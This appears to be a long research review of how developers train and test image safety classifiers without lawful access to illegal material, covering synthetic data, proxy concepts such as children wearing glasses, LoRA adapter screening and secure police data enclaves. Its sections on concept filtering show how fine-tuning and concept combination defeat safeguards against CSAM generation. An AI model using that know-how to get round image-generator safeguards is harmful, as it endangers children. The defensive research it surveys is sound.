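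Hashes are also poorly suited to harms that depend on context. Blocking the photograph of bleach in MSTS, for example, would be pointless because the picture is harmless on its own. Two memes with the same background picture could have similar hashes even if one caption is hateful and the other is harmless. A still from a terrorist video may match a listed image even when a news organisation publishes it in a report about the attack.

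A developer can't train an image classifier on a hash list, because a classifier learns from pictures and the list contains none. The studies of NeuralHash suggest that a program could learn to sort the hashes into rough categories. That program would have far less information than a model that processes the picture itself, and it would not teach a vision-language model how to respond to an illegal upload.

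The same limit applies to benchmarks. Researchers can test a hash system with lawful photographs, as McKeown and Buchanan did, because a good perceptual hash should match altered copies of any picture. But they can't use a hash to test whether a guard model recognises that the original picture breaks a safety policy, so a benchmark with millions of CSAM hashes would still have no test images in that category.

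## Synthetic images as replacements

Hash lists contain no pictures, so developers who need training or test images have to get them elsewhere. One option is to make them with a generative model or rendering software. This can supply scenes that are rare, private or expensive to license, and a dataset can include a stabbing without a real victim. But criminal law often applies to what an image shows, regardless of how it was made, and classifiers trained only on synthetic images often do poorly on photographs.

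### How teams make synthetic safety data

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes how the company made training images for a guard model:

1. Write a policy for each harm category, with exceptions and a few examples. The model has three policies, covering sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore.
2. List topics, groups of people, settings, regions and picture styles.
3. Combine entries from these lists into prompts. One example combined terrorism, weapons, an African setting and a pointillist style.
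4. Generate the pictures. Google made about 10,000 per policy with Imagen, its own image generator.
5. Label them. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, judged whether each picture broke the policy.
6. Check the results, then adjust the lists, examples or generator settings and repeat.

Google also generated borderline pictures from prompts that an earlier guard model had misjudged. Without them, the F1 score fell from 93.7% to 91.3% for dangerous content and from 85.0% to 82.3% for violence, but didn't change for sexual content. These scores come from generated test images, so they don't show whether the borderline pictures helped with photographs. The training data also included 120,000 real web images, chosen because their captions suggested a possible violation.

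Synthetic images need labelling because a harmful prompt doesn't always produce a harmful picture. Poppi and colleagues started with real photographs and harmless captions, had a language model rewrite each caption around a harmful concept, and generated a picture from the new caption. They then labelled the new captions and pictures separately. About 39% of the pictures were safe. For example, a caption about fraud may produce an ordinary office scene. If they had labelled everything unsafe, the caption, the picture or both would have been mislabelled in 47.7% of cases.

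Automatic labels have their own errors. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four safety classifiers on 1.5 million real photographs, and each flagged between 0.94% and 3.38%. Together they flagged 6.1%, but fewer than one in ten of those photographs were flagged by more than one classifier. The four agreed even less on synthetic images. A team that labels with a single model could therefore get a very different dataset by choosing another.

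Rendering software avoids much of this uncertainty because the team decides what happens in each scene. *GTA-Crime* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 videos made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V to resemble security camera footage. Of these, 146 show shootings, 124 show stabbings and the rest show people walking or standing. The researchers set the time of each attack in advance, so they could label every frame without watching the video. Each frame took about a second to generate, and the whole dataset took roughly 57 hours.

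### NVIDIA's limited use of synthetic data

NVIDIA's process for its Nemotron 3.5 guard model has eight stages, from collecting initial examples to labelling the finished ones. Singh and colleagues say that synthetic data can fill gaps in categories that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce, but they used it mainly for refusals and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. They list their data sources in approximate order of size, and synthetic data comes last.

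NVIDIA's model page, *nemotron-3.5-content-safety*, reports that the company also used synthetic data to add examples of harmless requests that led to unsafe answers. Such examples were rare in its human-labelled data. Synthetic data made up only about 10% of the training data for the previous version of the model, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B*.

Most of these uses involve text. A developer can write a refusal to a request for illegal images without making any image, but this doesn't test whether the guard model would recognise an illegal image. NVIDIA's process is therefore weak evidence that synthetic images can supply examples for legally restricted categories.

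### What the law forbids

AI-generated CSAM and fake intimate images of real people can be as illegal as real ones. Making them can itself be an offence, so deleting them at the filtering stage doesn't remove the legal risk. Teams that try to generate only lawful images also face this risk, because a set of sexual images of fictional adults may include some that appear to show someone under 18.

Other laws can apply to synthetic images. The English ban on extreme pornography covers realistic images, which could include generated ones. A generated diagram with working instructions for a bomb could be as useful to a terrorist as a copied one. The US law on animal crush videos, however, covers only actual cruelty to living animals, so a fully synthetic picture probably falls outside it, although distributing the picture could still break general obscenity law.

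### What image generators' terms forbid

An image generator's terms can forbid pictures that are legal to make, and these terms vary widely. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which covers early versions of Stable Diffusion, forbids breaking the law, exploiting minors and harassing people, but it has no general ban on violent or sexual pictures. In July 2025, Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, added a ban on sexually explicit content to its acceptable use policy. Qwen-Image has an Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what users generate.

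Online services often have broader bans and also filter prompts and outputs. Google's policy for its generative AI services forbids sexually explicit content but lets the company make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. A researcher would still depend on Google to allow the work.

Some terms also limit what customers can do with lawful pictures. OpenAI's business terms, for example, have allowed customers to train classifiers on its models' outputs only if they don't distribute or sell the classifiers. That would prevent a university from publishing a guard model trained on pictures from OpenAI's models. Google didn't face this restriction with ShieldGemma 2 because it owns the generator.

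If a service's filters block the most severe requests, the dataset will contain mostly milder pictures. A guard model could do well on those and still miss a severe photograph.

### How generated pictures differ from photographs

If every harmful training example is generated and every harmless one is a photograph, a classifier may learn to recognise generated images instead of harmful ones. It could score perfectly by detecting traces of the generator, then miss a real photograph of an attack. Developers can reduce this risk by including generated images and photographs in both the harmful and harmless groups.

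*Labels or Input?* (2025) describes generating harmless versions of hateful memes from Facebook's dataset and adding these versions to the original training set. Since all the new memes are harmless, a classifier could learn to treat signs of AI generation as evidence that a meme is safe.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, analysed when good results on synthetic images guarantee good results on real ones. The guarantee depends on how well the synthetic images cover the real ones. Suppose no kind of image is more than *C* times as common in real use as in the synthetic set, and the same labelling rules apply to both. Then:

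excess error on real images ≤ *C* × excess error on synthetic images

Excess error is how much a classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. If *C* is 5 and the excess error on synthetic images is 2%, the excess error on real images is at most 10%. But if the generator never produces some kind of real image, no finite *C* exists, so there is no such limit, no matter how many synthetic images it produces.

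Odunlami and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that was wrong on only 0.5% of synthetic images but 99.25% of real ones, to show how much the two error rates can differ. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce so large a gap. Among the normally trained models they tested, those that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones. They still recommend careful testing on real images, which most developers can't do for CSAM.

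### Better-looking pictures can be worse training data

Newer image generators produce more realistic pictures, but these aren't necessarily better for training. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 200 kinds of ordinary object and tested them on real photographs. A classifier trained on photographs was 73.0% accurate, compared with 45.5% for one trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022) and 9.9% for one trained on pictures from Qwen-Image (2025).

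The newer generators tended to produce attractive pictures that covered less of the variety in real photographs. They reproduced the overall shapes of objects better than textures and fine detail. The experiment didn't include harmful images, but texture could matter even more for some of them, for example when a guard model has to distinguish blood from paint.

Detailed prompts improved the results, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues got theirs by having a language model describe real photographs of the same objects. A team that can't hold the real images can't do this. Some safety datasets use much simpler prompts. For *SAFEERASER*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) generated 1,193 of their 3,000 images with the prompt "A photo of" followed by a keyword. They then checked the pictures by hand, which can remove bad images but can't add variety.

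Singh and colleagues' complaint that the synthetic images in VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench are blurry concerns a different problem, and they give no measurements to support it. The label "synthetic" fits MM-SafetyBench, which used Stable Diffusion and pictures of text, but it less clearly fits VLGuard. Results from Adamkiewicz and colleagues also suggest that replacing blurry pictures with sharper generated ones wouldn't necessarily produce better training data.

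### UnsafeBench: real and generated images compared

Qu and colleagues tested the same classifiers on UnsafeBench's real and AI-generated images. The table shows F1 scores for classifiers trained on different images. A dash means the classifier doesn't cover that category.

| Classifier | Training images | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violence, real | Violence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
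| Q16 | Real | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4V | Not public | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

The three classifiers trained on real images scored 5 to 11 points lower on generated ones. Many of their mistakes were on images in artistic styles or grids of small pictures, both common among the generated images.

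MultiHeaded is the most useful case for a team that wants to replace photographs, because its safety training used only generated images. It outperformed NudeNet on real sexual images, despite training on about 800 images to NudeNet's 160,000. But MultiHeaded is built on CLIP, which was pretrained on web images, so real photographs still contributed to its result. On real violent images, MultiHeaded scored far below Q16, which also uses CLIP. Generated images therefore seem to have replaced real ones much better for sexual content than for violence, at least in this small training set.

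These comparisons are approximate because the real and generated sets contain different scenes and different shares of unsafe images. GPT-4V's F1 score for hate fell from 0.556 on real images to 0.254 on generated ones, but only 44 of the generated images were hateful, and this imbalance lowers F1. Most of the generated images also came from old versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Results for ShieldGemma 2

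Google tested ShieldGemma 2 and three other models on its own generated images and on 603 real and generated images from UnsafeBench, which it relabelled under its own policies. The table shows F1 scores for sexual content, with every model using Google's policy.

| Model | Google's generated images | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6% | 64.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 80.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3% | 57.1% |
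| Gemma 3 | 82.5% | 50.4% |

ShieldGemma 2's score dropped 24 points on UnsafeBench, but the other models' scores dropped by 23 to 38 points without training on Google's generated pictures. The drop therefore doesn't show that ShieldGemma 2 had learned features specific to those pictures. UnsafeBench was probably harder for all the models, or had a smaller share of sexual images after relabelling. ShieldGemma 2 still had the highest score. Because its training combined generated and real images, the result supports mixed training but not replacing photographs entirely.

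### Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones

*Active shooter detection and robust tracking utilizing supplemental synthetic data* (2023) compared rendered synthetic images with photographs for training a system to locate guns. It used mAP50, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well a system finds objects in roughly the right place. Training on one synthetic set alone scored 0.03, compared with 0.255 for real images. Both scores are low, but the synthetic images were almost useless by themselves. Combining synthetic and real images generally worked best.

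**Violence.** Kim and colleagues tested whether their game videos would help five existing systems detect violence in real security footage. The real training set had only 27 videos of shootings and 45 of fights. The researchers compared training on real videos alone, adding the game videos directly, and adding them with domain adaptation, which adjusts the numerical features extracted from the game videos to resemble those of real videos. The table shows the AUC, where 50% is no better than guessing.

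| System | Real only | Real and game videos | Real and adapted game videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM | 85.43% | 84.98% | 87.27% |
| UR-DMU | 86.04% | 81.39% | 86.47% |
| MGFN | 82.55% | 79.37% | 83.64% |
| CLIP-TSA | 78.23% | 81.46% | 81.71% |
| VadCLIP | 76.25% | 77.08% | 77.11% |

Adding the game videos directly made three of the five systems worse. After domain adaptation, all five did better than with real videos alone, but the average gain was only 1.5 points, and the test set had only 56 real videos. The test set also had no category for stabbings, so Kim and colleagues matched their stabbing videos to real fights. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the systems would detect a real stabbing. Domain adaptation also requires some real videos, which limits its use for images that developers can't hold.

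The evidence is weaker for hateful images. Facebook's memes were only partly artificial because they used stock photographs, yet Kirk and colleagues found that they differed from memes people actually share. *AnimalFarm* (2026) provides 4,370 fully generated hateful images of human-like animals. It describes training detectors on 698 of these and testing them on 3,495 others. All the images from one scene stay in the same part of the dataset, so a detector can't score well by remembering a scene from training. But the hateful test images are also generated, so the results don't show how well the detectors would handle hateful photographs or ordinary memes.

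### Mixing real and synthetic images

Even a few real images can make synthetic data much more useful. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022) kept the training set at 3,510 pictures and varied the share that were real. When only a small number were real, the system scored 82.05 out of 100 on real test images, 10 points more than with synthetic pictures alone and almost five more than with real pictures alone. The pictures didn't show harmful content, so the gain may be larger or smaller for safety data.

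Qu and colleagues used both real and generated images to train a guard model called PerspectiveVision. On five datasets from other sources, its average F1 score was 0.836, about the same as GPT-4V's 0.830. Its advantage was larger on a set of 800 generated images, where it scored 0.675 and GPT-4V scored 0.577. Qu and colleagues credit the generated training images for this, but the two models differ in many other ways.

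When images are lawful but scarce, a reasonable approach is to generate most of the training set, add some of the available real images, and save the rest for testing. A team with 72 real self-harm images, for instance, might learn more by testing on them than by adding them all to a large synthetic training set.

### Advantages of synthetic images

Synthetic images can spare real victims from having their injuries or abuse shown to annotators and researchers, but a generator may still produce a recognisable likeness of someone in its training data. Annotators may also find a realistic generated image as distressing as a photograph.

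Teams can also choose how many examples of each harm to make. Kim and colleagues made 270 videos of potentially fatal attacks, while their full comparison collection of real footage had 50. A team can balance examples of an attack across places, times of day and groups of people, which makes a guard model less likely to associate violence with one group. But the generator may add stereotypes of its own, so the team has to check the results.

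Synthetic images are often easier to share too. In the United States, an image made entirely by AI generally has no copyright, so there may be no photographer to pay or credit. But an image that closely copies a protected photograph can still infringe copyright, and footage from a commercial game contains its publisher's artwork. Kim and colleagues published both their videos and the software for making more, which also avoids broken links. Other teams are more cautious. For example, Qu and colleagues share UnsafeBench only on request and for research, partly because it contains realistic unsafe images.

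Finally, platforms also need to moderate generated images. A company that screens an image generator's output has to test its guard model on generated pictures, because photographs would be an imperfect substitute. The test pictures should include harmful ones. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that tools for detecting AI-made images gave lower average scores to explicit pictures when trained only on ordinary subjects. Tools whose training included more varied images from the web did better on explicit pictures. Test sets also need regular updates, because each new generator may produce different kinds of pictures.

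### Which categories synthetic images can fill

| Images needed | Can developers generate them? | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and violence | Usually, within the generator's terms | Adding to real training images |
| Self-harm and severe injuries | Often legal, but some services refuse | Adding variety, with real images kept for testing |
| Hateful images | Depends on the country and how they are shared | Testing guard models on AI-generated hate |
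| Adult sexual content | Sometimes, but many terms forbid it | Training nudity detectors |
| NCII | Not without the consent of the person shown | No direct replacement |
| CSAM | No, for ordinary developers | No direct replacement |

The evidence for replacing real images with synthetic ones is strongest for weapons and violence, although the gains in tests on real footage were small. For self-harm, the argument is mainly that synthetic images are needed, because none of the experiments above measured how well a model trained on synthetic wounds handles real ones.

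Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is difficult to replace with synthetic images, even where generating sexual images is legal. Pictures of fictional adults can help train a model to detect nudity, but not a lack of consent, because a picture often doesn't show whether the person consented. Developers could at least use generated pictures of volunteers to test whether a system recognises a real person's likeness.

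## Lawful stand-ins for illegal images

Researchers who can't legally hold or generate an image can sometimes study a lawful substitute. To evaluate a safeguard, they can check whether it blocks a proxy concept, a harmless combination with a structure similar to the illegal one. To build a detector, they can divide the illegal category into lawful parts, such as age and nudity, and train a model to recognise each part. The results of both methods are useful only if they also apply to the illegal images, which researchers can rarely check.

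### Glasses in place of sexual content

An image generator can combine concepts it learned from separate pictures, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might be able to produce CSAM without any in its training data. For this reason, Thorn and other groups recommend removing images of children from training data that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these groups' recommendations.

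*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tested whether concept filtering works. Asking a model for CSAM would be illegal, so the team used pictures of a child wearing glasses instead. The glasses stood in for sexual conduct because, like nudity, they can affect how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

The researchers trained image generators from scratch on two public collections of captioned images, with and without the pictures that an automatic filter flagged as showing children. They then prompted each model to generate a child wearing glasses, and human raters judged whether the generated images showed one.

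### Measuring difficulty

No test can cover every possible request, so the study measures how many requests someone would need. If *r* is the chance that one request produces the unwanted picture, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent requests is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The difficulty is the smallest *n* for which

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ α

where α is the chosen probability of success. Solving for *n* gives ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − *r*), rounded up. The table uses an α of 0.95.

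| Chance of success per request (*r*) | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

Making success ten times less likely only makes the task take about ten times longer, and a computer can produce a picture in seconds. The study suggests that a developer could instead set a minimum time for the task, such as 20 years. At ten seconds per picture, *r* would have to be below about one in 21 million. To be 95% confident of this, the developer would have to test about 63 million pictures without a failure.

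### What the filter achieved

The team compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in images. The best caught 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child but also flagged 35% of those that didn't. A filter this accurate would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions of images.

The table shows the results for the two collections. CC3M contains varied web images, and LAION-Face contains images in which software detected a face. The team used the same filter on both, but it was less accurate on LAION-Face.

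| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of child images caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Requests needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age without filtering | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age after filtering | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

Needing twelve requests means that the filtered model still produced a child wearing glasses in about 22% of attempts. The unfiltered model needed only a few requests fewer. A more determined user would have needed nine requests for CC3M and seven for LAION-Face.

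The filter's one substantial effect was to make the children look about seven years older. That could make a model less useful to some offenders, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

The protection almost disappeared when the team assumed that a user could download the model's weights and train it further. After further training, the filtered CC3M model needed one more request than the unfiltered one, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more. Filtering also made no significant difference when someone adapted a model to depict a particular child.

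A perfect filter wouldn't solve this problem. To simulate one, the team chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after an existing model was trained. The model could not draw the character on request. After further training, 87 out of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

### Side effects on lawful pictures

The filter removed 27.2% of the CC3M images, although only about 7% of the collection showed children. By the team's estimates, about three-quarters of the removed images therefore showed no child.

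Removing so many pictures also changed how the models depicted related subjects. The filtered LAION-Face model produced fewer recognisable playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in the original dataset included children. Mothers looked older in pictures from both filtered models. The filtered LAION-Face model also showed women and mothers more often in paintings or other stylised images.

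A standard measure of overall image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer who checked only that measure could miss these effects. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed two of the problems on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M, including fewer playgrounds.

### How well glasses represent the illegal case

The results apply to CSAM only if a model combines "child" with "glasses" in roughly the way it would combine "child" with sexual content. The researchers chose glasses on that assumption, but they acknowledge that they can't confirm it and that CSAM is more complex. Their pictures show faces and clothed people, so the experiment doesn't cover images without a face or the effect of body pose.

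Some of these differences could make the glasses test too easy. Glasses cover a small part of a picture, while sexual content changes most of it. The filter may also have missed some pictures of children wearing glasses, which would have given the model direct examples of the combination.

In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, used a simpler experiment to avoid the need for direct examples. They trained models on pictures of people with blonde hair and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. No training picture showed both, but with enough examples of each, the models could generate blonde people wearing glasses. This supports the claim that image generators can combine concepts that appear only in separate training pictures. The experiment didn't measure how readily they combine children with sexual content.

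Other differences could make filtering look more effective in the glasses test than it would be in commercial models. These models learn from far more pictures than the test models did, and the test model trained on the larger collection needed fewer requests. The researchers expect filtering to be even weaker at commercial scale. However, companies that run models as online services can also block requests and check outputs, and the experiment included neither safeguard.

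The glasses test is therefore good evidence against relying on filtering alone, because the filter failed to remove a concept. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that a safeguard works, since it might block glasses and still allow something else. The researchers make a similar point about their measure of difficulty. A defence that fails after a few requests is inadequate, but one that withstands many may still be insufficient, because offenders may be willing to wait days for a result.

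### Screening model add-ons

Websites that host image generators also host LoRA adapters, small files that specialise a generator for a subject or style. Some offenders make adapters to generate CSAM. A host can't lawfully check a suspicious adapter by generating pictures with it, so researchers have looked for signs of its purpose in the file itself or in the model's internal activity.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) used apparent age as a stand-in. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 300 harmless adapters on synthetic faces of children, young people or adults. A simple classifier using only the adapters' weights distinguished the three groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.993). It also made no confident age predictions for 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures.

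In a further test, the researchers trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces. The more child faces an adapter had learned from, the more likely the classifier was to label it as a child adapter. This shows that the method measures age well, but what makes an adapter illegal is the combination of children and sexual content. The classifier could give the same label to an illegal adapter and to one a parent uses for making birthday cards. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee success on adapters that combine children and sexual content.

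Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, provide a rare comparison between a lawful stand-in and the real target. Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise into a model with an adapter attached and records the model's internal activity without producing a picture. They first used it to separate adapters trained on adult pornography from harmless ones. Then, through authorised organisations, they tested it on adapters that specialise in CSAM.

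The method identified every CSAM adapter for three image generators, but the samples were small. The last column of the table applies the formula for a test with no failures, which assumes that the samples are representative. That assumption is uncertain.

| Image generator | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
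| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

For FLUX.1-dev, the method also wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless adapters. At that rate, 100,000 harmless uploads would produce about 4,200 false flags for a host to investigate.

These results show that the method worked for CSAM as well as adult pornography, but not that the original classifier would, because the researchers trained a new one on examples that included real CSAM adapters. A host without such adapters couldn't train this new classifier.

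Choosing a method based on the lawful test would also have meant using the worse one for two of the three generators. On adapters trained on unfamiliar lawful datasets, a method based on raw weights did better than Gaussian probing for those two, but on CSAM adapters Gaussian probing did better for all three. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this reversal to the small number of CSAM adapters, which made the raw weights harder to learn from. A stand-in may therefore need to match the real material in quantity as well as content.

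### Detectors built from lawful parts

Police and platforms also need to recognise new abuse images, which hash lists can't identify. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "proxy task" for a lawful task that covers one aspect of recognising these images, such as estimating age, detecting nudity or identifying the type of room. The task should also reproduce the practical limits of police work, such as slow computers and few labelled images.

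Choosing useful tasks requires some knowledge of images that the researchers can't see. Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing without Looking*, proposed running automatic tools on police-held images and publishing only a statistical description. They demonstrated this on RCPD, a dataset held by Brazil's Federal Police. They describe the automatic results as "noisy and limited", but outsiders can still learn something from them about what a detector will have to handle.

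Room recognition is the clearest case in which researchers measured the same skill on both lawful stand-ins and real material. Coelho and colleagues tested a model that identifies the type of room in an image by comparing the image with five labelled examples of each type. A police agent labelled 374 images from a police collection for the comparison. The table also includes an earlier model that Valois and colleagues trained on a large set of public room pictures.

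| Model | Source of the labelled examples | Accuracy on public images | Accuracy on police images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valois and colleagues | Public images | 71.6% | 36.7% |
| Coelho and colleagues | Public images | 69.3% | 43.4% |
| Coelho and colleagues | Same collection as the test images | 73.5% | 63.4% |

The comparison is approximate because the police images included only six of the eight room types, and the first two police scores give each room type equal weight. Still, both models lost at least 25 points when they had only public examples. Police told the researchers that bedrooms in the public collection often looked like pictures from a magazine. Adding a few labelled examples from the police collection recovered much of the loss without changing the model's weights.

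Recognising the room also helps only indirectly with recognising abuse. When Coelho and colleagues used the same model to separate abuse images from others in RCPD, it was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it sorted another police collection of 4,592 images into abuse, suspected abuse and everything else, its balanced accuracy was 53.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

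### Combining the parts

*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) combined six proxy tasks and tested them on RCPD, a dataset of 2,138 images, of which 836 show abuse, 286 are adult pornography and the rest are harmless. Only police staff handled the images. Models trained for the lawful tasks converted each image into a list of numbers, and a small final classifier learned from those numbers which images showed abuse.

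The next table shows how well the final classifier did with each task alone and with the best combination. It uses the best score where the researchers tried several versions.

| Lawful task | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detecting nudity | 90.5% |
| Recognising the room or scene | 85.7% |
| Detecting objects | 83.6% |
| Detecting body pose | 82.7% |
| Estimating age and gender | 59.4% |
| Measuring skin tone | 52.2% |
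| Best combination | 91.9% |

The best combination scored 87.0% on a separate set of test images. Some drop from its earlier score was likely, because the team had chosen it from 127 possible combinations of seven models. An off-the-shelf image model with no special connection to abuse scored 86.1% on the same test, so dividing the problem into lawful parts added little accuracy. The main advantages of this approach are that police can see which parts influenced a decision and researchers can share everything except the final classifier, which learned from illegal images.

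Nudity detection did so well partly because pornography makes up only 22% of the RCPD images that don't show abuse. A detector that flagged every abuse image and every piece of adult pornography, and nothing else, would reach 89% balanced accuracy on RCPD without being able to tell a child from an adult. If pornography made up half of the images that don't show abuse, the same detector would score 75%. On a site that hosts only pornography, it would flag every image and so be useless. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of images may favour nudity detection.

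Age estimation seems to be the weaker part of the detector, even though age is what separates CSAM from lawful pornography. The age and gender model had a balanced accuracy of 59.4% on RCPD. A perfect child detector that ignored nudity would score about 85%, because the dataset includes about 400 harmless pictures of children. The model relies on visible faces, but the roughly 10% of images without one explain only part of the gap.

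Nudity models can also carry over biases from adult images. A police expert who reviewed the results found that the model placed images of girls in swimwear closer to adult pornography than it placed images of boys in swimwear. A detector that relied on this model might produce more false alarms for ordinary pictures of girls.

### Lawful training compared with real training data

The detectors tested on RCPD differ in how much they learned from real abuse images. The table shows the share of abuse images each detector caught and the share of its flags that were correct.

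| Detector | Use of police images | Abuse images caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuDetective (nudity) | Testing only | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| Macedo and colleagues (nudity and age) | Testing only | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Coelho and colleagues (rooms) | Five examples each of abuse and other images | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| Ernesto and colleagues (six tasks) | Training the final classifier | 87.5% | 88.6% |

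The two detectors trained without police images missed between a third and three-fifths of the abuse images, while Ernesto and colleagues' detector missed about an eighth. Some of that improvement probably comes from newer models, and the tests also differed. Half of the images in Coelho and colleagues' test showed abuse, so a detector that flagged every image would have been correct half the time. The fairest comparison would be between versions of the same detector trained with and without real images, but no experiment in the table did this.

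RCPD's labels also favour proxy tasks. An image is labelled as abuse if it shows a child aged 13 or under and nudity or sexual activity, which closely matches what the nudity and age models detect. The legal definition is broader, so a detector could do well on RCPD and still miss many illegal images, such as those of older teenagers.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* compares the two approaches in commercial use and reports that classifiers trained on confirmed CSAM can recognise signs of abuse that nudity and age models miss, for example when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A platform that uses only nudity and age models should therefore not treat an image as lawful just because they didn't flag it.

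### Open problems that stand-ins could help solve

Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems in preventing AI-generated CSAM, covering how developers build, release and maintain their models. They argue that most AI safety research depends on access to data and tests that the law prohibits for this subject, and they recommend proxy datasets for some of the work.

Stand-ins are best suited to general questions about how models learn. For example, it is still an open question whether removing 99.9% of the pictures of a concept, rather than 94%, would stop a model from learning it. Researchers could remove different shares of the pictures of many harmless concepts and look for a consistent threshold. If the threshold differed greatly between glasses, hats and animals, they would have little reason to trust any single figure for CSAM.

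Similar experiments could test whether a model can learn two concepts without being able to combine them, or whether a developer can remove a concept so thoroughly that further training doesn't restore it. The project's website, *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, also recommends using proxy data to develop ways to protect children's photographs from AI editing.

Stand-ins are much less useful when the problem depends on what offenders do. A filter for harmful requests has to recognise the language offenders use, which can't be learned from requests for images of children wearing glasses. Kale and colleagues note that the test requests researchers invent may not reflect real behaviour, and that there is no public benchmark for such filters. For work that needs real material, they recommend that AI companies arrange secure, limited access through reporting hotlines and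 police.

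## Training and testing inside bodies allowed to hold illegal images

Police forces and reporting hotlines can lawfully hold child sexual abuse images that AI developers can't. Some let outside researchers send in a model, which trains or runs on the holder's computers so that the images stay there. The researchers get back a trained model, its scores or a statistical summary. Companies also sell or lend classifiers trained on confirmed CSAM, but they publish little about the classifiers' accuracy.

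### Who may hold the images

Police hold the images as evidence. Hotlines such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation hold them to process reports, identify victims and get copies removed. Kale and colleagues summarise what each group may do, mainly under US law:

| | Hold CSAM | Train a detector on it | Generate it to test a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
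| AI developers | Generally no | Generally no | No |

A hotline can help to train a detector, but it can't test an image generator's safeguards by prompting it for CSAM. Police can do both, although they may lack the money or technical skill.

Developers may have one limited exception. Kale and colleagues say developers can sometimes convert images found on their own services into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a picture) and train a detector on those. The planned UK testing defence probably won't give developers a wider right to train on CSAM.

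### How a model gets in and out

The best-documented system is Australia's Data Airlock, which the Australian Federal Police developed with researchers at Monash University. Rolan, Dalins and Wilson (2022), in *The Data Airlock*, describe how the first version handled a job:

1. A researcher uploads the code for a model, including instructions for preparing the data and dividing it into training and test sets.
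2. Police data specialists read the code and look for anything that could carry images out, on purpose or by accident. They sign the approved version on a separate computer.
3. A secure server checks the signature, so altered code won't run, and opens an isolated workspace.
4. An encrypted store gives the job one-time access to the images. Staff have to visit this store in person to load images into it.
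5. The model trains without any contact with the researcher. Afterwards, the server disconnects the images and deletes the workspace.
6. Police staff examine the trained model, results and logs by hand, and release what they approve.

Rolan and colleagues report that outside researchers developed and improved CSAM classifiers this way without seeing the images. The paper gives no accuracy figures, so it shows that the arrangement is practical but not how good the classifiers were.

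A person can check a short report or a graph by hand, but nobody can look through millions of weights and tell whether they contain information about particular images. The first version didn't protect the models themselves. Instead, the police kept them for their own use and trusted the researchers not to pass them on.

Data quality was also a problem. The labels came from past criminal investigations, and researchers who can't see the images can't easily spot wrong labels or processing faults. Police specialists had to prepare the data and stay involved throughout.

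Monash University's *Over-exposed* announced that the system would let researchers around the world develop and test models on police data. However, the version Rolan and colleagues describe served one police force, ran one job at a time and wasn't designed for several outside groups.

### Research on police and hotline datasets

Brazil's Federal Police run outside researchers' models on their RCPD dataset. Laranjeira and colleagues argue that such data should "forever be" private and held only by law enforcement agencies. Several teams have reported results on RCPD, so it works a little like a shared benchmark, although each team depends on the police for access.

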